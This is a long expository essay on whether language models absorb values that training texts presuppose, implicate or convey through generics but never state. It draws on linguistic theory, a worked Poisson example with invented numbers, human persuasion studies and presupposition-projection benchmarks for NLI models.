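# How language models absorb values that training texts presuppose but never state

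## Presupposition, implicature and unstated values

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, much of which contains judgements about what is good or bad, normal or odd. Writers state some of these judgements outright, as when a columnist argues that people should spend less time on their hobbies. They leave many more unsaid, either because they take them for granted or because they expect readers to work them out. Philosophers and linguists have studied unsaid content since Gottlob Frege's work in the 1890s, and we can use their distinctions to ask whether a language model can pick up a value that its training texts rely on but never assert.

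Most readers would take the sentence "Maria finally stopped wasting her evenings on painting" to assert that Maria no longer spends her evenings painting. The writer presupposes, but does not assert, that she used to paint in the evenings and that doing so was a waste. A reader who answers "No, she didn't" will seem to deny that Maria stopped. Disputing the judgement on painting takes a longer and ruder reply.

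### What a sentence takes for granted

A presupposition is content that a sentence treats as already accepted, and a trigger is a word or construction that introduces one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists triggers including verbs such as "know" and "stop", clauses with "before" or "after", and definite descriptions such as "the Prime Minister". In the Maria sentence the trigger is "stopped", since nobody can stop what they have not been doing. The sentence presupposes a value judgement because the writer describes what she had been doing as wasting her evenings. Without "stopped", the judgement would be much easier to deny, because "Maria didn't waste her evenings on painting" can mean that she painted every night and spent the time well. "Finally" adds a smaller hint that the change was overdue.

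Unlike assertions, presuppositions project, which means they survive when the sentence is negated, turned into a question, put in an "if" clause or qualified with "maybe". Trying a sentence in these four forms is the standard check for projection, which Koev calls the family-of-sentences test in *Meaning Projection*.

- Maria hasn't stopped wasting her evenings on painting.
- Has Maria stopped wasting her evenings on painting?
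- If Maria has stopped wasting her evenings on painting, she will have time for the choir.
- Maybe Maria has stopped wasting her evenings on painting.

A speaker could utter any of these without believing that Maria has stopped. The wasted evenings remain in all four. ("Finally" has gone because it sits badly under negation.)

Why should negation leave a presupposition alone? An early answer, Peter Strawson's, builds the effect into the definition: one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. Irene Heim's later account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out, derives it from the way a conversation takes in new information. Let C be the set of possible worlds compatible with everything the conversation has established so far, and let C + S be the worlds that remain once the parties accept the sentence S. Heim's rule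 is that C + S has a value only if the presuppositions of S hold in every world in C. The rule for negation is then

C + not-S = C − (C + S)

Updating a context C with "not-S" means subtracting C + S from C. This requires computing C + S first, so "not-S" needs the same background as S. In a conditional, the "if" clause updates the context first, so the main clause's presuppositions need to hold only in the worlds that remain. This correctly predicts that someone who says "If Maria ever wasted her evenings on painting, she has stopped wasting them" takes no view on whether she wasted any. Because a sentence can contain a trigger such as "stopped" without committing its speaker to the presupposition, counting triggers in a body of text would overstate how much its writers take for granted.

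People's judgements do not always fit the formula. For *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) collected 1,279 English passages containing triggers, wrote a version of each with the opposite polarity, and asked five people per item how likely the presupposed content was to be true. For temporal clauses with words like "before", the majority verdict stayed the same under negation in 96.0% of items. For verbs of beginning and ending, such as "stop", the figure was 74.8%, and the changes went in both directions about equally often. It fell to 31.3% for verbs that take a clause as their object, though that group deliberately included "say" and "think", which few linguists would expect to presuppose anything. Projection with "stop" is therefore a strong tendency, and there is reason to check such sentences on people before using them to test a model.

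A speaker can also cancel a presupposition, but only under some conditions, such as when the sentence is negated. "Maria hasn't stopped wasting her evenings on painting, because they were never a waste" is a little combative but makes sense. "Maria stopped wasting her evenings on painting, but they were never a waste" does not. When the trigger is in a plain affirmative sentence, the speaker can cancel the presupposition only by taking the sentence back.

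### How a listener comes to accept it

This section has so far treated presupposition as a property of sentences, but the philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats it as something speakers do. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) defines presupposing something as taking it for granted, or at least acting as if one did, as part of the background that the parties to a conversation share, which he calls the common ground. In the simplest case, the common ground consists of common belief, which means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. But people may also assume something for the sake of argument, or keep up a pretence that both sides see through, so what they presuppose can differ from what they believe.

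Speakers constantly presuppose things their listeners did not know. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that Alice has a sister, but he can tell that she is treating it as common knowledge. He has no reason to doubt her about her own family, so he comes to believe it without comment. David Lewis called this silent acceptance accommodation. According to *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979), if someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition "springs into existence", other things being equal and within limits, provided that nobody objects.

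Accommodation goes smoothly when the new information is unremarkable. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of a listener who knows nothing about a speaker's pets, and who will accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" more readily than the same sentence about a penguin. Similarly, a reader who already half thinks of hobbies as idleness will pass over the Maria sentence without noticing, while a painter may well object. Presupposition should therefore be best at passing on values that are already close to common in a community, and poor at introducing strange ones. The paper also cites behavioural experiments in which people processed presupposed content faster and more shallowly than asserted content, and other work that found presupposed content more persuasive. These findings concern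 human readers with limited attention, and may not carry over to a program that trains on every word.

### Implicature and generics

Two other kinds of unsaid content are called implicature, a term the philosopher Paul Grice coined for what a speaker conveys without saying it.

Conversational implicature depends on the situation. Suppose someone asks a neighbour whether Maria is a good mother, and the neighbour replies, "Well, she paints every evening." The neighbour has said nothing about Maria as a mother. But Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, held that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by following maxims of quantity (give as much information as the purpose requires), quality (say what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). The reply looks irrelevant unless the neighbour thinks Maria's painting affects how she treats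 her children, so a listener who assumes it is relevant infers that the neighbour thinks this. If the question had been how Maria keeps busy, the same words would have conveyed no criticism. The neighbour can also withdraw the criticism without contradiction by adding "and the children love it".

Conventional implicature is attached to particular words. In "Maria paints, but she is a responsible mother", the speaker asserts that Maria paints and that she is a responsible mother, and "but" adds that the first somehow counts against the second. Potts (2006), in *Into the conventional-implicature dimension*, analyses "Thora is a baby, but she is quiet" in the same way, with the added meaning being roughly that babies are not usually quiet. He says "roughly" because such meanings resist exact paraphrase. With Maria, the added meaning could be a claim of fact, that women who paint tend to neglect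 their children, or a judgement, that a mother should not be painting, and "but" does not indicate which. Either way, "No, that's wrong" would normally be heard as an objection to one of the two assertions, not to the contrast. The contrast also survives negation, as in "It is false that Maria paints but is a responsible mother".

Theorists disagree about how to classify "but". Kent Bach argued that it contributes to what the speaker says, because an accurate report of the sentence has to keep the word, as in "He said that Maria paints but that she is a responsible mother". Other boundaries are also uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists "stop" and "regret" with "but" as triggers of conventional implicature, and *Presuppositions, Conventional Implicature, and Beyond* argues that some conversational implicatures project as well. A teaching chart by Potts,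 in *Diagnosing different kinds of meaning*, sorts the cases with three tests. If the speaker can cancel the meaning, it is a conversational implicature. If the speaker cannot cancel it and it does not survive negation, it is an ordinary entailment. If it does survive negation, it is a presupposition when the speaker can mention it beforehand without sounding redundant, and a conventional implicature otherwise. The last test works well for asides such as "Lance, the cyclist", though badly for "but", because "Painters make poor mothers. Maria paints, but she is a responsible mother" does not sound redundant. For the study of values, the label matters little as long as one knows how the content behaves.

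Generics are a third way for texts to convey unstated values, after presupposition and implicature. A generic is a generalisation without a quantifier, such as "ravens are black" or "boys like trucks". It doesn't specify how many members of the group have the property, and its truth depends only loosely on the number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most are. Because generics are so vague about frequency, they can also be heard as norms. "Mothers spend their evenings with their children" is on its face a description, but many people will hear in it what mothers ought to do. Haslanger (2015), in *The normal, the natural and the good*, observes that "normal" has the same double use and can mean either what is statistically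 probable or what is as it should be.

Experimental evidence, most of it from children, indicates that generics convey more than their content. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, review studies that used a picture book to introduce an invented people called Zarpies. Some participants heard generics ("Zarpies are scared of ladybugs") and others heard about individuals ("This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs"). Those who heard generics were more likely to think of the traits as inborn and fixed, and the effect lasted for at least several days. In recordings of parents, those who used proportionally more generics about gender had children with more fixed views of gender, even when the researchers counted only generics that went against the stereotype, such as "Girls play football". That result is a correlation, and parents who talk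 a great deal about girls and boys may differ in other ways, but if the pattern holds, a sentence that contradicts a stereotype can also strengthen the assumption beneath it. Saul, in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, examines the wider question of whether generics deserve their reputation for spreading prejudice.

| Carrier | Example | Value conveyed | Does it project? | Can it be cancelled? |
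|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Maria stopped wasting her evenings on painting" | Painting was a waste of her evenings | Usually | Only when the trigger is embedded, for instance under "not" |
| Conversational implicature | "She paints every evening", in answer to "Is she a good mother?" | Her painting is bad for her children | Usually not | Yes |
| Conventional implicature | "Maria paints, but she is a responsible mother" | Painting counts against being a responsible mother | Yes, though Bach disputes it for reported speech | Hardly ever |
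| Generic | "Mothers spend their evenings with their children" | Mothers ought to do so | Unclear for the norm; the claim itself does not | Yes: "though there is no reason they should" |

### Facts, values and whose values they are

Most of the linguistic literature is about presupposed facts. "Maria stopped painting in the evenings" presupposes that she used to paint then, which her diary or her family could confirm or refute. "Maria stopped wasting her evenings on painting" presupposes the same fact, but also the judgement that painting was a waste of her time, which that evidence can't settle. Researchers who test whether a model notices a false presupposition can choose one that is plainly false, as Sieker and colleagues did with invented appearances by German politicians at rival parties' conferences. With a value, there is usually no agreed answer to mark the model against, so researchers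 have to ask whether the model's later output tends to favour the same judgement as the text.

A sentence can also state a value while presupposing only a fact. "Maria regrets spending her evenings on painting" presupposes that she spent them that way and asserts that she now thinks badly of it. The judgement is explicit and attributed to Maria.

In the original sentence, it is harder to tell whose judgement this is. If the sentence comes from a letter, the writer presumably thinks the painting was a waste. If it comes from a novel, the judgement may belong to a narrator whom the author means readers to distrust. It may also be Maria's own, since novelists often adopt a character's point of view without writing "she thought", a technique called free indirect discourse. Koev treats this as a matter of perspective, meaning whose state of mind a piece of content reflects, and distinguishes it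 from projection, which normally ties content to the speaker or narrator. Evaluative words such as "tasty" or "a waste" are especially prone to such shifts, because readers can always ask whose opinion they express. Irony can reverse the judgement, and a verb of thinking can attribute it to someone else. A writer who says "Her mother believes that Maria has stopped wasting her evenings" can go on to say that the evenings were never a waste.

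A corpus that contains the Maria sentence a thousand times is therefore weaker evidence about its authors' values than it seems. A learner might also conclude from it that painting is a waste of time, or only that a certain kind of narrator talks as if it were.

### What it means for a language model to have a value

A language model usually goes through several stages of training, of which pretraining is the first and largest. The model receives a stretch of general text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the error is largest when that probability was very low. A vast number of these steps produces a base model, which continues whatever text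 it receives and has had no training as an assistant.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train it further on example conversations with the kind of replies they want. In preference optimisation, they train it to favour the higher-ranked answers in pairs or lists ranked by people or other models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the ranked pairs. Other methods first train a separate model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training, which covers instruction tuning and everything after it, uses far less text than pretraining, and much of that text concerns how the assistant should answer questions.

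In research of this kind, a model has a value if its outputs consistently favour some things over others, even when the wording and setting change. This does not imply that the model feels or experiences anything. For example, a model would meet this definition if it tended to write stories in which mothers who paint are wasting their evenings, but did not write such stories about fathers who paint. A single story of this kind would not be enough.

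An observer can measure such a pattern directly, by asking the assistant about its values, or indirectly, by inferring them from its choices. If asked whether painting is a waste of time, an assistant may reply that hobbies enrich people's lives, which is a stated value. But when the same assistant plans Maria's week, it may treat her painting as the first thing to cut, and an observer may infer a value from that choice. If the plan relies on that value without asserting it, the value is presupposed, and it can contradict what the assistant says when asked.

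Do language models learn values that their training texts convey only by presupposition, implicature or generics? How can experimenters distinguish values learned this way from values learned from explicit statements in other texts? When developers tune a model into an assistant, do they remove these values or only stop the model from expressing them?

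## Why predicting text could teach values that nobody states

Pretraining changes a model only by improving its predictions of the next token, so it is not obvious how the model could learn a value that no sentence asserts. The main argument that it could is about authors. Someone who thinks of hobbies as idleness writes differently from someone who does not, and a model that can tell from the first half of an essay which of the two wrote it will predict the second half better. In steps:

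1. Authors who hold a value choose different words from authors who do not, even in sentences that never assert it.
2. An author's choices are consistent enough that the early part of a document carries information about the rest.
3. A model that uses this information gives higher probability to the words that come next, and so has a lower training error.
4. Training therefore favours models that represent the author's value, whether or not anyone states it.

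An experiment on generics supports the first step. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012), in *Cultural transmission of social essentialism*, led some parents to hold the essentialist belief that members of an invented group share a deep, inborn nature. These parents then used more generics when they talked about the group with their children. Because the researchers had induced the belief, they could attribute the extra generics to it, which they could not have done from recordings of ordinary family talk.

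The second and third steps become precise if one treats a corpus as the work of many authors with different beliefs. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, write the probability of a text z as

p(z) = Σ p(w) p(z | w)

where w ranges over the belief states an author might have, p(w) is the probability that a contributor to the corpus has that belief state, and p(z | w) is the probability that such an author writes z. The model never observes w. But it follows that the correct probability for the next sentence s, after a passage z, is

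p(s | z) = Σ p(w | z) p(s | z, w)

and p(w | z) is a running estimate of who is writing. Their example is a text that begins "We swung our swords", which is likelier to come from a Viking hero in a medieval poem than from a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. An ideal predictor would accordingly expect more swords and fewer filters. In the paper w stands for beliefs about facts, but the algebra stays the same if w includes values. It fixes only the ideal predictor's output, though. A real network might come close to that output without any internal state that corresponds to an author's values.

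The fourth step depends on how much a model gains by tracking a value, and here it helps to put in some numbers.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that either all of a website's contributors regard painting as a waste of time or none do. Suppose also, using made-up figures, that contributors who hold this value assert it an average of 0.5 times in a batch of 1,000 documents and presuppose it 10 times, in sentences like "Maria finally stopped wasting her evenings on painting". Contributors who don't hold it assert it 0.1 times per batch, perhaps when they are playing devil's advocate, and presuppose it twice, because people pick up turns of phrase without thinking about them.

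Assume also that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Let a be the average for holders and b the average for others. A batch with k sentences of the relevant kind then favours the hypothesis that holders wrote it by

k ln(a/b) − (a − b)

nats, a nat being the unit of evidence that goes with natural logarithms. Each sentence adds ln(a/b). The second term allows for the higher rate at which holders write such sentences, so that a batch with none of them counts against holders. For batches that holders wrote, k averages a, and the expected evidence is a ln(a/b) − (a − b).

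| Kind of sentence | Holders (a) | Others (b) | Ratio | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.4 nats |
| Presupposition | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8.1 nats |
| Presupposition, if others have taken up the phrase | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.2 nats |

One presupposition gives as much evidence as one assertion, about 1.6 nats, because both are five times as common among people who hold the value as among people who don't. Presuppositions give more evidence in total only because they are more frequent. Starting from even odds, the 0.4 nats from assertions bring the odds to 1.5 to one, while the 8.1 nats from presuppositions bring them to about 3,300 to one. Around 61% of the batches that holders write contain no assertion of the value. Assertions could match this evidence by being more distinctive only if non-holders asserted the value less than once in fifty billion documents.

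In the last row, people who do not share the value presuppose it nearly as often as those who do, so the presuppositions carry less information than the handful of assertions, even though they are twenty times as common. This is likely with the most widespread values, because everyone uses the idioms that presuppose them. The Poisson assumption also overstates how much information the presuppositions carry, since writers repeat their favourite phrases and a tenth "wasting her evenings" from the same person adds less information than the first.

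A larger difficulty is that a model generally predicts one document without seeing the other 999. Spread over the batch, 8.1 nats come to 0.008 per document. Identifying the author's group also reduces training error only slightly. Suppose half of all batches come from holders. A predictor that used the average rate of six presuppositions per batch for everyone would lose about 1.5 nats per batch compared with one given the author's group. If each document has 1,000 tokens and the error averages two nats per token, the total error on the batch is two million nats.

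A model would gain little from representing a value that affected only a single phrase. The argument therefore depends on values that affect many choices, such as which activities a writer calls productive, which characters a novelist rewards, and what people cut first from a budget. Representing one such value could improve thousands of predictions. Training can also accumulate evidence from separate documents in the model's parameters, and researchers have trained models that inferred a hidden fact from hints scattered across their training data.

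### Why writers leave out the obvious

In the figures above, presuppositions are twenty times as common as assertions. The exact ratio is arbitrary, but there is reason to expect presuppositions to be more common. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) cites Gordon and Van Durme's 2013 point that texts rarely report common facts and concentrate on what is unusual, which is known as reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) explains this bias by Grice's maxim of quantity. People who give only as much information as they need to will not mention that a banana is yellow.

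Colour is a convenient test because researchers can ask people what colour things are. *The World of an Octopus* compared answers collected this way with the colours mentioned in text. On all but one measure, the text matched people's answers less well for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Writers tend to mention a colour when the reader could not have guessed it.

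Whether models correct for this seems to depend on the model. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that every model it tested matched the colour frequencies in Wikipedia better than it matched people's judgements, and that larger models did no better. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3 and PaLM, then among the largest models, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Models are much larger now, so the second result is probably the better guide to current models. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) adds that reporting bias makes it harder for a model to separate likely events from unlikely ones, and that people have a similar problem. Blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals, for example, reflect the patchy information in what sighted people say.

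People probably rarely state the values their community takes for granted, for the same reason that they rarely state that bananas are yellow. But a writer can easily produce a book without mentioning the colour of bananas, whereas a judgement about how people should spend their time will affect the book's plot, adjectives and jokes. Counting assertions may even mislead, because people tend to write "painting is a waste of time" when they expect somebody to disagree. The count may therefore reflect how disputed a value is more than how many people hold it.

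### What a perfect predictor could recover

If writers follow Grice's maxims, their habit of leaving things out becomes a source of information in itself. The main result of Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen is a proof that a perfect predictor of such writers' text would contain enough information to reveal which sentences entail which others. They define a Gricean speaker as one who produces a text z with probability proportional to exp(αI − c), where I is the information that z gives a listener about the speaker's beliefs, c is the cost of saying it (its length, for instance), and α is a positive constant that sets how much information counts against cost. The listener absorbs everything at once, so repeating something conveys nothing. Writing $ for the end of a text, they show that a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when

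p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

A speaker who has said "Maria paints every evening" tells the listener nothing new by adding "Maria paints." She will therefore add it, rather than stop, only as often as she would repeat "Maria paints" after saying it once.

The proof assumes speakers who never gain anything by being redundant, and a predictor whose probabilities are exactly right. The second assumption is hard to meet. The paper estimates that simple counting would need about 10^10 sentences to test entailment between four-word sentences, which is roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10^17 for ten-word sentences. A trained model can generalise beyond raw counts, and even a simple model based on runs of three words did this in a simulated language with seven utterances. But the formula requires the probability of saying the same thing twice, and since people seldom do that,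 a model can get it badly wrong with almost no effect on its training error. The same concern applies to any value that shows up only in rare sentences.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, later tried the formula on real models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, it picked out entailments well above chance, and models that predicted text better also did better here. But it worked backwards. Entailed sentences were more likely to follow than the theory allows, so the researchers had to reverse the sign of the score. (For sentences built with "and" and "or", the original direction worked better.)

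To find out why, they searched books, news, Wikipedia and online reviews for sentences that the preceding five sentences already entailed. These made up 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source, whereas Gricean speakers should produce fewer than one in 10,000. Of the examples they sorted by hand, 44% were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer complained that a beer arrived with a lemon in it, then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." The researchers suspect that explanations caused the reversal, since people often give their reasons and then state a conclusion that already follows from them. They also acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could have caused it.

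These results concern entailment and apply only partly to unstated values. "Maria stopped painting" both entails and presupposes that she used to paint, so the theorem covers facts of that kind. Whether her painting was a waste is not a fact about the world in the same sense. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also prove a more general result, without the Gricean assumption, that a perfect predictor encodes any relation of meaning that affects the probability of some text. By analogy, it should encode any value that affects the probability of some text, which is the first step of the author argument. However, the general proof doesn't show how to extract the relation, and the reversed sign is a reason to check any extraction method derived from a theory of ideal writers against what people actually write.

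### Three objections

A model can represent an author's values without adopting them, just as a biographer can predict what Napoleon would have wanted without wanting it too. The model has to be able to continue both the painter's diary and her disapproving neighbour's letters, so the judgement in its output will depend on what the prompt suggests about the writer. Often the prompt suggests very little, and the estimate of w then depends on the mix of authors in the training data. If 60% of the documents in the invented example came from holders, a predictor with no clue about authorship would presuppose that painting is a waste 6.8 times per 1,000 documents. That is closer to the holders' 10 than to the others' 2, so the model would lean towards the majority's value by default. If the lean disappears as soon as the prompt hints that the writer paints, it is hard to call it the model's own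 value, because it does not persist across settings. The case for calling it the model's own would be much stronger if the model still treated painting as a waste when planning a week for a painter.

A second objection is that word association could produce the same effect. Compare "Maria stopped wasting her evenings on painting" with "Maria stopped wasting her evenings and took up painting". Both put "painting" close to "wasting", but they convey opposite judgements of painting. A model that had learned only which words occur together would treat the two sentences as the same evidence, and might still write unflattering things about painters. The mechanism may not matter much to someone harmed by the output, but it affects what we should predict, because an association should fade when a prompt replaces painting with an unfamiliar pastime that the same authors would also look down on.

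The third objection is that in a large corpus somebody usually does state the value, and that person is often a critic. A critic who writes "This town thinks that a mother who paints is wasting her time" states what the town's other writers only presuppose. Replies to stereotypes can do the same. In *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023) took 227 pairs of a post and a stereotype that it implied, and generated replies with GPT-3 and a set of templates. Several of the templates name the stereotyped quality. A joke that merely implied that Scots are drunkards might thus get the reply that lots of people are drunkards, and a model trained on the exchange would encounter the quality in plain words only in the reply. Finding a value in a model trained on the open web therefore does not show that presuppositions taught it, and researchers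 who want to show this have to control what the training text contains.

### What human readers take from unstated content

People pick up values and beliefs from wording that never asserts them, although the evidence that presupposing persuades better than asserting is weaker than it appears. In *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them*, Thoma, Becker and Kißler (2023) ran three experiments in German, asking people to rate the persuasiveness of short advertisements or politicians' statements. Each message came with or without a presupposition trigger, and followed a sentence that either supported the presupposition or left readers to accommodate it, that is, to take it as given. For example, one shampoo advertisement told readers that "you too" could replace plastic bottles, after a sentence that did or did not mention other customers who do so.

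| Trigger | Messages | Participants | Effect of trigger when readers had to accommodate | Effect when context supplied the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "too" (*auch*) | Green advertising | 124 | +0.23 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| "again" (*wieder*) | Pharmaceutical advertising | 83 | +0.33 | −0.26 |
| Factive verbs, such as "know" | Political statements | 76 | +0.59 | +0.05 (not significant) |

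The effects, measured on a seven-point scale, are modest but consistent, and they appear only when the presupposed content is new to the conversation. However, participants rated how persuasive the message was, and nobody checked whether their beliefs had changed. The comparison is also looser than the title suggests, because none of the three experiments compared a presupposed claim with the same claim plainly asserted by the writer. In the first two, the "assertion" was the same sentence without "too" or "again", so it did not assert what the other version presupposed. In the third, the factive verb was replaced with one such as "believe", which leaves open whether the politician is right.

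Allaway and colleagues came closer to that comparison, though it was not their main purpose, and their result points the other way. Participants agreed with a stereotype more often when they saw it stated than when they saw only a post that implied it. Many of the posts were crude jokes, so the tone may have kept some people from agreeing.

Stories also often convey values without stating them. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, cite psychological research suggesting that the lessons readers draw from a story can persuade them more than explicit moral instruction. They also point out that readers can draw different lessons from the same story. The fable of the ant and the grasshopper may teach one reader that hard work pays off and another that those who have plenty should share.

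The evidence is stronger for generics. The Zarpie experiments described earlier come from the first two studies by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek, who found the effect in adults as well as in preschool children. Participants had only slight exposure to the generics. According to PsyPost's *Generic language helps fuel stereotypes*, each picture had one line of text, and participants read or heard the book twice. Together with the study of parents, these experiments show that holding an essentialist belief leads people to use generics, and that hearing generics leads other people to adopt that belief.

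The exact meaning that the generics convey is less certain. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged four to nine about a new social group, using generics about either biological or cultural properties. The children always concluded that the properties were no accident. But the youngest attributed them to upbringing, while the older ones attributed them to nature or upbringing depending on the kind of property. A generic may therefore convey that there is a reason for the pattern and leave listeners to infer what it is.

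Listeners also have to estimate what share of a group a generic statement applies to. In the model in *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2019), the statement means only that this share exceeds some threshold, which the listener doesn't know. If a listener starts out thinking every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and every threshold too, hearing the statement will raise their average estimate of the share from a half to two thirds. A listener with firm prior beliefs will arrive at a different figure from the same words.

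Even when a sentence asserts equality, its wording can affect which group readers think is more able. In *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, Chestnut and Markman (2018) asked 640 American adults either which sex is naturally more skilled at mathematics or which has to work harder to be good at it. Of those who had read nothing beforehand, 67% gave the answer that favoured boys. The others first read a summary of real research that had found no difference between the sexes, in one of four wordings. Boys were still favoured by 71% of those who read that "girls do as well as boys", but by only 32% of those who read that "boys do as well as girls". When the subject included both sexes, as in "girls and boys do equally well", the figure was 52% or 53%, depending on which came first.

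The proposed explanation is that the second term of such a comparison serves as the standard. "Zebras are like horses" sounds better than "horses are like zebras" because horses are the more typical animal. In a further experiment, people who were asked directly judged that such sentences favoured neither sex. A writer can thus assert one thing and unintentionally convey something close to its opposite in the same sentence, without readers noticing. This complicates the author argument, since the wording may reflect a habit of the language more than the writer's beliefs. A corpus full of well-meant statements about girls and mathematics could therefore carry the assumption that those statements were supposed to correct.

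### Does the comparison with readers hold?

The usual explanation for why presupposition persuades people is that they scrutinize presupposed content less. *The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies* argues that a presupposition puts its content into words but hides that the speaker is proposing it as true, so the listener has less occasion to object. *Recalling presupposed information* (2023) holds that presupposed content does not attract attention or prompt analytical judgement. The reading times in Thoma and colleagues' third experiment do not fit easily with this explanation. Readers spent an average of 3.8 seconds on a sentence with a factive verb when they had to accommodate its presupposition, and 2.6 seconds when the context had supplied it. They were evidently working harder, though filling in the background may have left them less attention for judging it.

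Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in training, applies the same error-reducing rule to assertions, presuppositions and all other text. It has no step that scrutinizes claims, so presuppositions can't gain influence by avoiding scrutiny. The extra persuasive effect that some experiments find presuppositions have on people is therefore no reason to expect a similar advantage in pretraining. If they have one, it should come from how often they appear and the range of contexts they appear in.

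People and models may even differ in which unstated values they absorb. People accommodate familiar values more easily than outlandish ones, but a model has no comparable resistance to strange values. For a model, an outlandish phrase is merely improbable, and improbable tokens generally cause larger parameter changes.

Human readers' scrutiny could still affect the model through its training data. When somebody writes online that painting is a waste of time, others reply that it is not, and the model trains on their replies too. A presupposition is harder to challenge, so readers may more often let it pass without comment. In that case, asserted values would appear in the corpus as disputed and presupposed ones as settled, and readers' inattention would indirectly affect the model. Researchers could test this conjecture by counting how often replies challenge each kind of content.

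## Whether models notice and accept what a sentence takes for granted

Suppose a user pastes "Maria finally stopped wasting her evenings on painting" into a chat and asks what the writer thinks of painting. A model that replies "The writer thinks it was a waste of her time" has noticed the presupposed judgement. Suppose the user then asks, "Since Maria has stopped wasting her evenings on painting, what should she do with them?" A model that simply suggests a choir has accepted the judgement, at least for that conversation. A model may notice the judgement but dispute it, or accept it without being able to state it when asked.

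Researchers have tested both abilities by prompting models that have finished training. Neither kind of test shows what a model learned from such sentences during training, which only made their words more probable. A model might explain the Maria sentence perfectly and still have no tendency to cut painting first when it plans someone's week. Another might have picked up that tendency from thousands of similar sentences but fail a question about what "stopped" presupposes. Accepting a presupposition is no better evidence, because an assistant trained to be helpful may go along with whatever a user takes for granted and behave differently in the next conversation.

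Whether a model can recover what a sentence presupposes helps indicate what kind of learning is likely. A model that cannot distinguish the Maria sentence from the version where she "took up painting" has probably learned little from either beyond word association.

### Tests of projection

The early tests asked whether models know that presuppositions survive negation, questions, "if" and "maybe". Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, introduced IMPPRES, a set of more than 25,000 sentence pairs that a program built from linguists' templates. The task is natural language inference: the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). From "Jo's cat yawned" the program makes five premises, one plain and four with the sentence negated, questioned,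 put under "if" or qualified with "it's possible that". It pairs each with "Jo has a cat", "Jo doesn't have a cat" and "Amy has a cat", for which the right answers are entailed, contradicted and neutral. ("Entailed" covers presuppositions here.)

A model that ignored the word "not" would get many of these right by accident. The researchers therefore added control pairs to check, for example, that the model treats "Did Jo's cat yawn?" as leaving open whether it yawned. They counted an answer as evidence of projection only if the model passed the matching control and also found the presupposition in the plain sentence. On the remaining items, BERT, an early language model that they had trained further on inference examples, recognised the presupposition at least 80% of the time. It did well with possessives such as "Jo's cat" and with "only", but not with verbs like "stop", and it almost never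 inferred that "both flowers" means there are exactly two.

A much cruder model, which adds up a numerical code for each word and so ignores word order, failed most of the controls. Yet on the items that passed the filter, it recognised projected presuppositions at least 90% of the time. Jeretič and colleagues explain that a trigger generally produces its presupposition wherever it appears in the sentence, so a model can do well just by spotting the trigger. Projection is thus a weak test of understanding, because the right answer stays the same when the sentence changes, and a model can give it without detecting the change.

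NOPE, the collection of natural sentences by Parrish and colleagues described earlier, also includes more informative exceptions, where readers thought that negation removed the presupposition. "Brother S burst into tears" conveys that he was not crying before. Readers were less sure of this when given "Brother S didn't burst into tears", perhaps because he might already have been crying softly. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a larger model, was within four percentage points of RoBERTa's in every cell.

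| Readers thought the content followed from | Accuracy on the affirmative sentence | Accuracy on the negated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 90% | 89% |
| The affirmative version only | 81% | 33% |
| The negated version only | 35% | 68% |

The model's answers nearly always matched readers' judgements when the presupposition survived negation, but were wrong two times in three when it did not. Overlapping words do not explain most of its successes, since its accuracy fell only a little when the researchers changed a hypothesis slightly, for instance from "There are two sides of town" to "There are three sides of town". Its errors may have come from giving too little weight to "not" or from failing to detect when context cancels a presupposition. PROPRES, a dataset from 2023, combined the two designs by collecting human judgements on triggers in all the forms that IMPPRES had used.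 People's judgements varied with the combination of trigger and form, and the best model did not fully match them.

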